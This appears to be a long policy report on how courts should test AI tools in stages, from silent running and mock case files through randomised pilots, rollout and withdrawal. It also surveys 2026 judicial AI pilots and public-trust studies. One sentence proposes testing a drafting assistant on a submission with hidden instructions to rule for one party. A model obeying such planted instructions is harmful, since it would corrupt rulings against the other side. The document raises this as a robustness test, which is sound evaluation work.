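In silent running, the tool processes live cases but nobody involved in the decision sees its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why a good result on past cases is not enough.

Researchers built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, the model had an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients without telling the doctors its predictions. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

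The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be a file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 or better on a further set of patients. (The final model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.)

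A court could easily have a similar accident. Suppose clerks start using a new code for a warrant after a missed hearing, and the software doesn't recognise it. Our theft defendant misses court, but his failure-to-appear score stays the same. Tests on old cases would never reveal this, but a clerk who checks 200 live scores by hand each month probably would.

Silent running also shows how often the tool would have disagreed with judges who had not seen it. The tool can change at most that share of decisions. Dane County's trial included a silent run, because staff calculated the PSA in every case but printed it only for even-numbered ones. The commissioner and the tool disagreed in slightly more than 30 percent of the cases without a printout, and showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. So the PSA changed fewer than one in five of the decisions it could have changed.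 A court that finds 4 percent disagreement in silent running can expect the tool to change very few decisions, and can skip the trial.

This stage has no agreed length. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after deployment, says silent testing is not yet standardised. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at GOSH, a children's hospital, ran a model silently for six months on 1,052 admissions and checked its accuracy each month. They found out how long each child stayed soon after the model made its prediction, but a bail court may wait a year or more to learn about new arrests. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier event that is correlated with the outcome of interest. For a court, this could be whether the person came to the first hearing after release.

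Silent running is also a good time to test the tool on inputs likely to make it fail. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says developers must document how a model handles deliberately difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before doctors use it. The equivalent for a drafting assistant would be a file with contradictory dates, or a party's submission containing hidden instructions to rule in that party's favour.

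### Realistic files

The next stage shows judges the tool's output on mock case files, where their decisions can't send anyone to jail. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy* recommends that the first studies with users follow DECIDE-AI, an international guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI advice. The review says these studies should examine overrides, ease of use, disruption to normal work, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. DECIDE-AI is meant for live care, but a court can collect most of the same information from mock files first.

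Besides planted mistakes and a comparison group without advice, the test needs files with good advice. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the judges' accuracy when its advice is right, and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy with the tool is

(1 − *e*) × *c* + *e* × *w*.

Suppose judges alone decide 80 percent of files correctly. With good advice they get 92 percent right, and with bad advice 50 percent. If the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, their accuracy is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 50, or about 88 percent, and the tool helps. If it is wrong in 30 percent, their accuracy falls to 79 percent and the tool does slight harm. The break-even point is an error rate of about 29 percent. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the files the tool gets wrong are no harder than the rest.)

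The court needs both stages because it estimates *c* and *w* from the mock files and *e* from silent running. Testers shouldn't plant mistakes in half the files, because judges who keep finding errors will become more careful than they are at work.

Tests with mock files can't reproduce a judge's fear of blame or the time pressure of a crowded afternoon. Kwong and colleagues found that untrained users needed less than a minute on average to get a prediction. That is quick for a clinic, but a commissioner in Dane County saw up to 40 people in an afternoon. On the busiest afternoons, an extra minute per person would add 40 minutes.

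### A small pilot, and how many cases it needs

The pilot randomly assigns the tool to some live cases. Before it starts, the court has to choose one main outcome and work out how many cases it needs to detect a change in that outcome. By the usual standard, the trial should have only a 5 percent chance of finding an effect if the tool has none. It should also have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect the court hopes for if the tool has it, which researchers call 80 percent power.

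For an outcome that happens at rate *p*₁ without the tool and *p*₂ with it, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. To detect a fall in new arrests from 27 to 25 percent, the court needs

7.85 × (0.197 + 0.188) / 0.02² ≈ 7,500 cases per group.

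The difference is squared, so an effect half as large takes about four times as many cases to detect. A bail tool probably has a very small effect on arrests, so testing one takes many cases. In Dane County the PSA changed about 6 percent of decisions, and researchers estimated that bail affects the behaviour of about 5 percent of people. If the changed decisions involve typical defendants, the effect on arrests is 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.3 percentage points. The last column of the table uses Dane County's pace of 2,262 hearings a year.

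| Change the trial has to detect | Cases per group | Years in Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool rises from 70% to 75.6% | 1,000 | 1 |
| New arrests fall from 27% to 25% | 7,500 | 7 |
| New arrests fall from 27% to 26.7% | 340,000 | 300 |

The first row matches an actual result. Ben-Michael and colleagues used about 950 cases per group, and their estimate of the 5.6-point rise in agreement had a standard error of 2.0 points. The rise is 2.8 times its standard error, the ratio required for 80 percent power.

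### Rearrest as a criterion

A single court cannot test a tool by requiring it to reduce rearrests, because nearly every tool would fail, including useful ones. To lower arrests by 2 points at that 5 percent rate, a tool would have to make judges stricter in 40 percent of all cases. The share would be far smaller if the tool could identify the people whose behaviour bail changes, but nobody has shown that a risk score can do that.

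A fall in rearrests would also be weak evidence of success by itself, because judges can lower rearrests by detaining more people. A pilot with 1,000 cases per group could find "no significant difference" and still miss a harmful effect, because its margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points in either direction.

Rearrest works better as a safety limit in a large rollout. A court system can decide in advance that it will not accept a rise of 2 percentage points in the rearrest rate. If the tool has no effect on rearrest, a trial with about 7,700 cases per group has an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise that large. A state, or several counties pooling their data, could supply that many cases.

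The pilot's main outcome should then be the judges' decisions. If a court adopts a tool to release more low-risk people without money bail, it can measure within months whether that happens. It can also count the days people spend in jail, which matter whether or not bail deters anyone.

A middle option is to count errors as Ben-Michael and colleagues do. A decision that changes from wrong to right counts in full, even when bail would not have altered the person's behaviour. Suppose the tool changes 6 percent of decisions. If every change corrects an error, errors fall by 6 percentage points, and a trial would need about 2,800 cases per group to detect the drop, based on Imai and colleagues' counts. If two-thirds of the changes correct errors and the rest create them, errors fall by only 2 points and the trial needs more than 25,000 cases per group. Adjusting for age, charge and record would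 reduce both sample sizes somewhat.

All of this depends on the 5 percent estimate, which is uncertain and comes from a choice between signature bonds and cash bonds that were often small. A tool used to decide who stays in jail could affect arrests more, because people can't commit crimes like burglary while they are detained.

### Cases, judges or courts

Chance can assign the tool to individual cases, to judges for all their cases, or to whole courts.

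| What chance assigns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Compares each judge with herself, so needs the fewest cases | The judge may apply what she learns from the tool to cases without it |
| Judges | Each judge works as she would if the court adopted the tool | Judges differ greatly, and colleagues talk to each other |
| Courts | Lawyers, assessors and supervision staff can adapt too | Needs many courts, which differ even more |

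When a trial randomizes judges rather than individual cases, researchers learn less from 300 cases before one judge than from 300 cases spread over many judges. The trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many cases as one that randomizes individual cases, where *m* is the number of cases per judge and *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between judges.

Suppose judges agree with the tool in 70 percent of cases on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Then *r* is about 0.01. With 300 cases per judge, the factor is 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4, so each group needs 4,000 cases instead of 1,000, heard by about 14 judges. Adding more cases per judge would help very little, because the trial would still need about 11 judges in each group even if each heard an unlimited number. Comparing judges with their own earlier records would reduce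 these numbers, because much of the difference between judges is stable over time.

Dane County could not have run this kind of trial because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases. Small courts would have to join with others to run one.

### When a judge sees the tool in only half her cases

Raji and Liu argue that a pilot that assigns cases may give the wrong answer about full use, because a judge's willingness to follow a tool can depend on how often she sees it. Assigning cases still seems attractive for a pilot because it needs so few of them.

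In their model, a judge has a decision she would make unaided. When the tool recommends something else, she follows it with probability *J*. In the first version of the model,

*J* = *b* + *a* × *s*,

where *b* is her basic willingness to follow the tool, *s* is the share of her cases so far in which she has seen it, and *a* is how strongly that experience affects her. The idea is that people under pressure like to work in a consistent way. A judge who gets a printout in every second case may stick to the routine she uses in the others, while a judge who always gets one may build her routine around it.

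Suppose the tool recommends cash bail 10 percentage points more often than the judge would order it on her own, and that *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4. In a pilot that shows her the tool in half her cases, *J* is 0.4, and the tool raises cash bail by 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. After full adoption, *J* is 0.6 and the rise is 6 points, so the pilot's estimate is a third too low.

The pilot can also overstate the effect. In the second version, a judge can respond to only so many warnings, so *J* falls as the share of her cases with a high-risk warning rises. Suppose *J* starts at 0.5, *a* is again 0.4, and the tool rates half of all defendants as high risk. In the pilot she sees a warning in a quarter of her cases, so *J* is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.4. After full adoption she sees one in half of them, so *J* is 0.3. The effect is therefore 4 points in the pilot but 3 after full adoption.

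In a third version, the judge trusts the tool less each time she sees it make a mistake. Raji and Liu note that this version does not fit situations where she makes her next decision before learning the outcome of the last one, which is normal in bail. It fits a research assistant better, because a judge can discover a false citation in a minute.

Raji and Liu simulated these effects with the Dane County data. Varying how often simulated judges saw the PSA changed the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges behave as the model describes, so it shows how large the distortion could be, not whether it happens. Nobody has yet measured *a* in a real court.

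There is some evidence of a different kind of carry-over, in which a judge learns how the tool works and uses that knowledge in cases without it. Dane County's commissioner thought he had learned to guess the scores when he had no printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each person's first case to make it more plausible that one case did not affect another. That addresses a judge's memory of a particular defendant, but not what the judge has learned about the tool. Imai and colleagues had also tested for spillovers between cases and found no significant ones. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have detected the effect in their model, where the judge responds to the overall share of cases that get the PSA. The test reshuffles which cases got the PSA but keeps that share at one half.

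A court system with enough judges can measure both problems by randomising twice. It first assigns judges to see the tool in none, half or all of their cases, and then, for the middle group, lets chance choose the cases. Suppose the results look like this:

| Judges who see the tool in | Cash bail in cases without the tool | Cash bail in cases with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 30% | – |
| Half their cases | 32% | 36% |
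| All cases | – | 38% |

An ordinary pilot would contain only the middle row and report a rise of 4 points. The effect of adopting the tool is 8 points, from 30 to 38 percent. Of the missing 4 points, 2 come from judges who apply the tool's lessons to cases without it, and 2 from judges who respond more when they see it every time. (These figures are invented.)

### Who should know which cases get the tool

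A judge has to know whether she is reading a risk score, so a trial of risk scores can't be double-blind the way a drug trial can. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore assume only that the defendant doesn't know whether the judge has seen one, which they call single-blinding. Dane County's hearings may have violated this assumption, because the commissioner discussed scores aloud.

Courts can protect this assumption by keeping the score out of the spoken hearing, though a defence lawyer may reasonably object to a judge relying on a number that nobody discusses. Blinding everyone who acts later is easier. Supervision officers should get the scores in all cases or in none, and the clerks who record missed hearings don't need to know which group a case belongs to. If the tool is a drafting assistant, the lawyers who grade the rulings shouldn't know which judges had it.

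A printout with the defendant's record but no score can serve as a placebo. Dane County's printout contained both, so its trial could not separate the effect of the score from the effect of a tidy summary. A pilot with three groups (no printout, record only, and record with score) could, but it would need 50% more cases.

### Harm to particular groups

A tool can help on average and still harm a minority, and pilots are poor at detecting that harm. Only 154 of the 1,891 people in Imai and colleagues' data were non-white women. Among them, 92 percent got a signature bond with the PSA and 79 percent without it. White women got one 79 percent of the time either way, so the apparent leniency towards women was limited to non-white women.

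In any one group, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But there were four groups defined by race and sex, and if the PSA had no effect, the chance of such a gap in at least one of them would be about 8 percent. A court that checks 20 groups should expect to find one "significant" difference even if the tool affects nobody. It should name a few groups in advance and treat any other difference it finds as a reason to collect more data.

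A model can also look safer than it is when it is tested on a small group. Kwong and colleagues report that their final model caught 100 percent of obstructed kidneys in girls, but they give no margin of error. The data contained only six such kidneys. A model that misses four in ten would still catch all six about 5 percent of the time.

Medical trials also often omit results for subgroups. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, nine reported results for any subgroup and three reported them by race or ethnicity. If a group makes up 8 percent of defendants, measuring results for that group takes a trial about 12 times as large as measuring them with the same precision for all defendants.

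A court that waits for proof of harm in a small group may therefore never get it. One solution is to require less evidence of harm than of benefit. The court might pause the pilot and have someone read the group's case files if cash bail rises by, say, 5 points more in one of the named groups than in the others, even if the gap isn't statistically significant. This rule will cause some false alarms, which delay the pilot by a few weeks, but a missed problem could keep people in jail.

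### Changes to the model during a trial

The PSA's points stay the same from year to year, but a language model's developer may replace it several times during a trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy* calls for a locked model in the silent stage. Locking makes the result easy to interpret, but the results of a two-year trial may then apply to a model that is no longer sold.

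The heart surgery review instead calls for a change-control plan that sets out in advance what developers may change and what they must check each time. For a court, correcting the list of statutes might only require rerunning the first-stage test cases. A new underlying model would need another silent run and new mock files, because it may make mistakes that judges have not learned to spot. A new policy rule that turns the same scores into stricter recommendations should count as a new tool.

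If the court allows updates, the trial measures the effect of a service that changes under known rules, which is closer to what a court buys. The researchers still have to record which version handled each case and switch every group to a new version on the same day. The pilot is also more likely to finish before the model is obsolete if its main outcome is a judge's decision rather than an arrest a year later.

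### Rollout in random order

If the pilot succeeds, the court system can extend the tool to more courts in random order. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. The heart surgery review describes this design and randomised trials in ordinary practice as the best ways to learn whether predictions change outcomes.

Suppose 12 courts start without the tool, and every six months three more, chosen by lot, begin using it. In the second half-year, three courts have the tool and nine don't. A new bail law or a rise in crime would affect all 12, so researchers can separate its effect from the tool's by comparing the two groups. Every court eventually gets the tool, which can make the design easier to accept than one that leaves some courts out.

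The method requires researchers to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, which is harder if judges lose interest in the tool, as they did in Kentucky and Travis County. The effect would then be weaker in the first courts to switch than in the last, so the analysis has to estimate it separately for each period since adoption. The early courts also need to use the tool for more than two months, which is how long the effect lasted in Travis County.

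The rollout can also move too fast. If three courts switch every three months, all 12 will have the tool within a year, before anyone knows whether people released in the first three were arrested again. Slower steps leave time to stop the rollout if the arrest results are bad. Alternatively, the testers can use decisions, jail days and missed hearings to decide whether the next courts switch, and accept that the arrest results will come after the rollout has finished.

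### Monitoring and withdrawal

The first year of general use needs the closest attention. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 AI medical devices in which 6 percent were linked to a recall, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

A court can keep checking records by hand and comparing predicted with actual outcomes, but the comparison becomes misleading once judges act on the scores. Suppose the tool gives 100 people a 50 percent chance of a new arrest, the court supervises them closely, and 35 are arrested. The tool may have become inaccurate, or the supervision may have worked. The court can find out which by withholding the tool from judges in a random tenth of cases. If half of the comparable people in those cases are arrested, the prediction was accurate.

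In a county the size of Dane, a tenth of cases is about 226 a year. With that many, a court could notice within two or three years if judges had largely stopped responding to the tool, but the margin of error on new arrests would be about 6 percentage points after one year. Several courts would have to pool their data to detect smaller changes.

Hospitals offer little guidance on the last step, withdrawing a tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds many proposals for who should own a model and when to retire it, but little direct evidence of how organisations handle either in practice. The court should therefore write its withdrawal rule before the tool goes live, when nobody has yet defended the tool in public. One workable rule is to switch the tool off on a set date, say two years after the rollout, unless someone other than the officials who chose it confirms that it still meets its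 limits. The chief judge should also be able to switch it off the same day for urgent problems, such as scores computed from the wrong person's records. Staff should keep preparing the plain criminal record that the score summarises, so that judges can hold hearings without the tool.

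## How courts are introducing AI tools in 2026

In 2026, courts in California, Michigan and India were trying out AI assistants for judges, and the UK government was planning a trial in England and Wales. Press reports and official statements from March to July mention no comparison group or published results for any of these projects. Pakistan's courts, by contrast, had randomly chosen which judges got an assistant first.

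### Los Angeles County

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026 it gave half a dozen civil judges a tool called Learned Hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The pilot runs into early 2027 and costs a little over $300,000.

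Shlomo Klapper, a former federal law clerk, founded the company that makes the tool in 2024. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A judge uploads the papers in a case, and the software organises the record, researches the law, analyses the arguments, drafts a ruling and checks the citations. The steps it follows depend on the type of motion. It can also imitate a judge's style from samples of the judge's earlier writing. The pilot mostly covers civil motions, such as motions for summary judgment, in which one side asks the court to decide a case without a trial.

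According to the company's announcement, Learned Hand links all its output to the source material in the case file and runs several rounds of verification. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling, which in California is a provisional decision that the lawyers can still argue against.

The links help a judge catch invented cases and misquoted documents. County District Attorney Nathan Hochman and a judge outside the pilot both told the Los Angeles Times they worried that a judge who reads a draft before forming a view may treat it as the starting point. The links do less to prevent this, because a draft can cite every case correctly and still favour the wrong side.

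Samantha Jessner, one of the pilot judges, says she decides first and drafts afterwards. If every judge works that way, the draft can't influence the outcome, though research the tool supplied earlier still might. The court could test whether drafts change outcomes by having judges record a provisional decision before they open one. Some judges would change their minds even without seeing a draft, so the court would also have to withhold the draft in a random share of motions and compare how often decisions change in each group.

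### Old motions or live ones?

Public accounts conflict on whether the judges are using the tool in real cases. The Los Angeles Times described judges who must edit drafts before adopting them, which implies live motions. Two months later, a court spokesperson told the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters that testing used motions judges had already decided, and that the court was months or years from putting such a tool into service (*California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, May 2026). CalMatters obtained the contract, which allows tests on live cases.

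If the spokesperson is right, the pilot resembles the first testing stage that medical researchers recommend, in which a tool is tried on past cases. At that stage, the court can compare each draft with the judge's actual ruling, but it can't learn whether drafts influence judges. If the tool is instead being used on live motions, the court has moved to a later stage without publishing results from an earlier one.

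The company's announcement gives the aim as exploring the tool's "efficacy" for "efficient case management", without naming a measure. If the court means time saved, six judges are enough to find out. With the usual 5 percent level and 80 percent power, the number of motions needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × (*σ*/*d*)²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the time a motion takes and *d* is the saving the court wants to detect. Suppose motions take five hours on average, with a standard deviation of three hours, and the court wants to detect a saving of one hour. It needs 15.7 × 9, or about 141 motions with the tool and 141 without. That is 47 per judge, if chance decides which motions get the tool.

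Finding out whether the rulings are any better takes far more. To detect a fall in wrong rulings from 10 to 8 percent, the court would need about 3,200 motions per group, and it would need lawyers to work out the right answer to each. (All these figures are invented, but the gap between the two sample sizes is realistic.)

A large time saving would also be ambiguous. A judge who reads all the papers to check a draft saves only the time she would have spent writing it. If a motion that used to take five hours now takes one, she has probably stopped reading some of the papers. The court should therefore record which source documents judges open, as well as how long they spend on each motion.

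### The path to criminal cases

The Los Angeles contract includes a road map for testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. It names two kinds of criminal motion, requests to exclude evidence from a trial and requests for relief after a conviction. The court had not started using the tool in criminal cases when either news organisation reported on it, and officials would not tell CalMatters in detail how they will decide whether that would be safe.

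In March, the two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues over lunch that the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. According to a judge who was there, the tool could draft tentative decisions on whether to reject a petition or let it go forward. Klapper and the court's chief executive, David Slayton, denied that the court plans to do this. The court later confirmed that the contract permits this use.

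Good results on civil motions would be weak evidence that the tool is safe for these petitions. Both sides of a summary judgment motion usually have lawyers, who can challenge a bad tentative ruling at the hearing. A prisoner can file a petition alone, and the court appoints a lawyer only after finding that the petition has merit. If the tool wrongly drafts a rejection and the judge signs it, a lawyer may never see the mistake.

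The mistake would also be hard to detect in the data, because a rejected petition gets no hearing and nobody learns what evidence a hearing would have produced. This is the selective labels problem again, with rejected petitions in place of detained defendants. A court could reduce the problem by sending a random sample of rejected petitions to a second reviewer who has not seen the draft.

Michigan's Supreme Court began using the AI tool Learned Hand in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, in criminal as well as civil cases. When the court refuses permission, it does not hear the full appeal, so a wrongly refused application is as hard to detect as a wrongly rejected petition.

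### Riverside County, and who finds out

Riverside County's court has a $10,000 agreement to test the same tool. Its users are mainly staff attorneys, who draft research memos for judges in civil and probate cases. The advice therefore passes through both an attorney and a judge, and either could catch an error or assume the other had caught it. A test that measured only the attorneys' accuracy would not show how judges use the memos.

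Neither Californian court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about tests on their cases. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, so a Los Angeles judge who follows the rule to edit every draft never has to disclose using the tool. This can leave the parties unaware that it was used. It also makes independent research difficult, because outsiders who want to compare appeals against rulings written with and without the tool cannot tell the two kinds of ruling apart.

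### England and Wales, and India

In June 2026 the UK's Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The assistants are meant to analyse case material, research the law, and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* in Scottish Legal News. Ministers believe the tools could save thousands of hours of preparation. The ministry promised tests in "highly controlled" environments before any wider rollout, and said AI would play no part in judicial decisions.

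Of the three tasks, identifying cases that are ready for trial is the easiest to evaluate. If the tool marks a case as ready and the trial then collapses because a report is missing, the court knows within weeks. But the court may never notice that a summary left out an important fact. If judges rely on such summaries, it is also hard to keep the promise that AI will not influence decisions, because judges decide partly on what they have read.

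The ministry may struggle to find judges who do not already use AI. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025 (Sargeant, 2026, *Artificial intelligence & justice*). A trial that gave the new assistant to half the judges would partly compare one AI tool with another, as happened in Pakistan.

India's government told parliament on July 31, 2026 that two tools for judges were in pilot testing. According to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026), the Legal Research Analysis Assistant helps judges research the law, while Digital Courts 2.1 transcribes and translates their dictation. The government has set aside about 536 million rupees (53.57 crore) for AI and other new technology in the courts. In IANS's account, the minister did not explain how the pilots would be evaluated.

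The table sets out what each court or government had said about its aims and next steps.

| Pilot | Stated aim | What decides whether it stops or expands |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | Efficient case management | Contract ends in early 2027; criteria for expansion not disclosed |
| Riverside County | Research memos for judges | Nothing announced |
| Michigan Supreme Court | Review of applications to appeal | Nothing announced |
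| Crown Court, England and Wales (planned) | Less preparation time | Tests before wider rollout; no pass mark announced |
| India | Help with legal research and dictation | Nothing announced |

These courts may have unpublished criteria. That would be better than having none, but officials could still relax the criteria after seeing the results.

### Judges who use AI without a pilot

Many American judges have started using AI on their own. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, an April 2026 Washington Post article by Wu, reports a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60 percent had used a tool from a list of popular AI tools at least once in their judicial work. About 22 percent used AI daily or weekly, so most of those who had tried it were not regular users.

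With 112 answers, the margin of error from chance alone is about 9 percentage points on the first figure and 8 on the second. Non-response could cause a much larger error, and Wu's article does not give the response rate. If a quarter of the judges the researchers contacted replied, for example, the true share of users could be anywhere from 15 percent, if none of the others had used AI, to 90 percent, if all of them had. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but judges interested in AI may well be more willing to answer questions about it.

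Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu that he has an AI tool build a timeline from the court filings before a hearing. He says this would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour. He may then ask the tool for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided the case. In Florida, Chief Judge Christopher Patterson's court is testing AI on old and active cases. Patterson called the preliminary results very positive but gave Wu no figures.

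*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts, summarises interviews with 13 judges. All 13 agreed that the judge must make the decision, and the benefit they mentioned most was saving time. The centre picked them because they had adopted AI early, so their care in using it may not be typical. The interviews can't show whether AI changed any of their rulings.

Human review has already failed in at least two federal courts. In 2025, judges in Mississippi and New Jersey issued documents that cited nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to the parties. The judges blamed an intern and a clerk who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, and the judges corrected them. Such errors might go unnoticed when one or both sides have no lawyer.

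### Evaluation of justice tools in the UK

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, commissioned Sargeant's review and published it in July 2026. The review is the broadest count of how often such tools are evaluated. She found 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, mostly in civil, family and administrative justice. Seven had a public evaluation, 37 had none, and one had an evaluation under way. Government bodies ran three of the seven evaluations, academics ran three, and a vendor paid for one.

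The 45 tools include 12 pilots and six that organisations were still only exploring. Those six had not yet been used, so they would not be expected to have results. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had no public evaluation, though some may have been evaluated internally.

Those who measured results usually measured time, often relying on users' own reports. Home Office officials who had an AI summary reported reviewing asylum interviews 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent. Department for Business and Trade staff using Copilot estimated that they saved 1.3 hours on each document they drafted, but that scheduling took 0.6 hours longer. The department found no evidence that these savings made staff more productive overall, and staff in legal and policy roles found the tool less suitable for their core work.

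Checking can also use up the time saved. When Hertfordshire's police tried a tool that drafted witness statements, Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found that calls were no shorter and reports took no less time. Officers had to correct invented details and muddled narratives.

Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free legal and practical advice, built a randomised trial into its AI assistant, Caddy. The trial randomly assigned advisers' requests for help to either Caddy or a supervisor. The government's AI team then published a few favourable findings in a blog post, but left out the full results, sample size and methods, so courts and other advice services can learn little from the comparison. Caddy has since reached six local offices, with a national rollout planned for 2026.

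Sargeant found no UK study of what happened to the people whose cases an AI tool had sorted, advised on or helped decide. She also found none that tested whether human oversight works in a deployed tool. Developers described some form of human review for 17 of the 45 tools and none for 10, and gave no clear answer for the other 18. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* lists what she suggests measuring, including whether people understand their rights, can take part in their cases and get fair outcomes.

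### Do people think it is fair?

A tool could make people trust the court less even if it changed no decisions. Sargeant describes two experiments in which Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) asked members of the UK public about a tribunal that hears benefit appeals. Some participants read about the usual process, while others read about the same process with AI summarising either the case papers or the hearing.

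| | Usual process | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle summary: process ensures fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Bundle summary: judge can make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Hearing summary: process ensures fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Hearing summary: judge can make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

The drops are large, and with more than 1,100 people in each experiment, they are not due to chance. But the experiments are hard to compare, because without AI, 57.9 percent called the process fair in one and only 23.3 percent in the other. This gap suggests that the descriptions differed, or that one figure counts everyone who agreed and the other only those who agreed strongly. The results therefore do not establish that people mind AI summaries of papers more than AI summaries of hearings.

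Brian Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found no such drop in Kenya. They asked 2,246 people about judicial decisions based on legal analysis from either a human or an AI law clerk, and respondents considered both kinds of decision about equally legitimate. Sargeant suggests that trust in local institutions or the wording of the questions could explain the contrast with the UK.

The comparison groups may also explain some of the difference between the Kenyan and UK results. In Kenya, both judges had a clerk's help, and only the kind of clerk changed. In the UK, participants compared the usual process with one that added an AI summary, and many described the AI as a shortcut. They may have objected to a judge relying on anyone's summary. A third version of the UK experiment, with a human assistant writing the summary, would separate distrust of AI from distrust of delegation.

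The cases in both countries were hypothetical. Someone who has waited a year for a benefit appeal might accept an AI summary if it brought the hearing forward, or might resent it more than a survey participant does. If people trust a ruling less when they learn that AI helped with it, as the UK results suggest, courts also have an awkward incentive to protect their reputation by not telling them.

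### What the law requires

The high-risk category in the EU AI Act of 2024 includes tools meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. An assistant like Learned Hand would probably fall into it if an EU court adopted one, while software that only schedules hearings or removes names from rulings would not. The duties for this category now apply from December 2, 2027.

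As adopted in 2024, the Act requires companies that supply such tools to manage risks, keep technical records, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and monitor the tools after they go on sale. They must also test the tools against measures and thresholds set beforehand. This resembles a staged evaluation, but the supplier chooses the thresholds and can meet them by testing a tool without judges. For example, a supplier could show that 95 percent of a tool's summaries contain no errors without finding out whether judges notice the errors in the other 5 percent.

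The Act also requires suppliers to design the tool so that people can oversee it, including by overriding its output and staying aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk tool. None of these requirements obliges anyone to compare decisions made with and without the tool. That comparison matters because the judges in the override study by Angelova and colleagues could always override the algorithm, and most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

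California's rules cover less. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court requires a court to adopt a policy before its staff or judges use generative AI. The policy must address confidentiality, discrimination and disclosure, and require users to take reasonable steps to check the output's accuracy. Standard 10.80 gives judges similar guidance for their work on cases. Slayton told the Los Angeles Times that the state's rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of AI but do not require disclosure.

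Neither Californian provision requires a court to provide evidence of how a tool affects decisions, before or after adopting it. The Los Angeles court could therefore extend its pilot to criminal motions without publishing any results from the civil ones, as long as its judges followed the policy. In India, the minister told parliament that the policies of the Supreme Court and the High Courts govern how judges use AI, so any requirement to provide such evidence would have to come from the courts.

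## Whether staged trials should be a condition of use

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's court rules require a court to find out how a tool changes judges' decisions before relying on it. If staged trials were a condition of use, a court could use a tool in all its cases only after the tool had met limits set in advance. This requirement would be worth the trouble only if trials reveal things that accuracy tests miss. Two large field experiments outside the courts help answer whether they do.

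### A risk score for child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where the child protection agency has to choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through the latest reports. For each one, a team heard the allegation, looked up the family's records and decided, usually within minutes, whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one for about 30 percent of reports.

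The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5 percent, and a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance. The formula used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with the agency. The workers knew that it did not use the new allegation. They could have looked up nearly everything it did use.

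From November 2020 to March 2022, a trial covering 4,681 children randomly assigned households to two groups, and the teams could see scores for only one of them. A family that was reported again stayed in its original group. One worker opened the tool after the team had heard the allegation, and it showed scores for only half the families. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they recorded the scores in at least 73 percent of the cases where scores were available.

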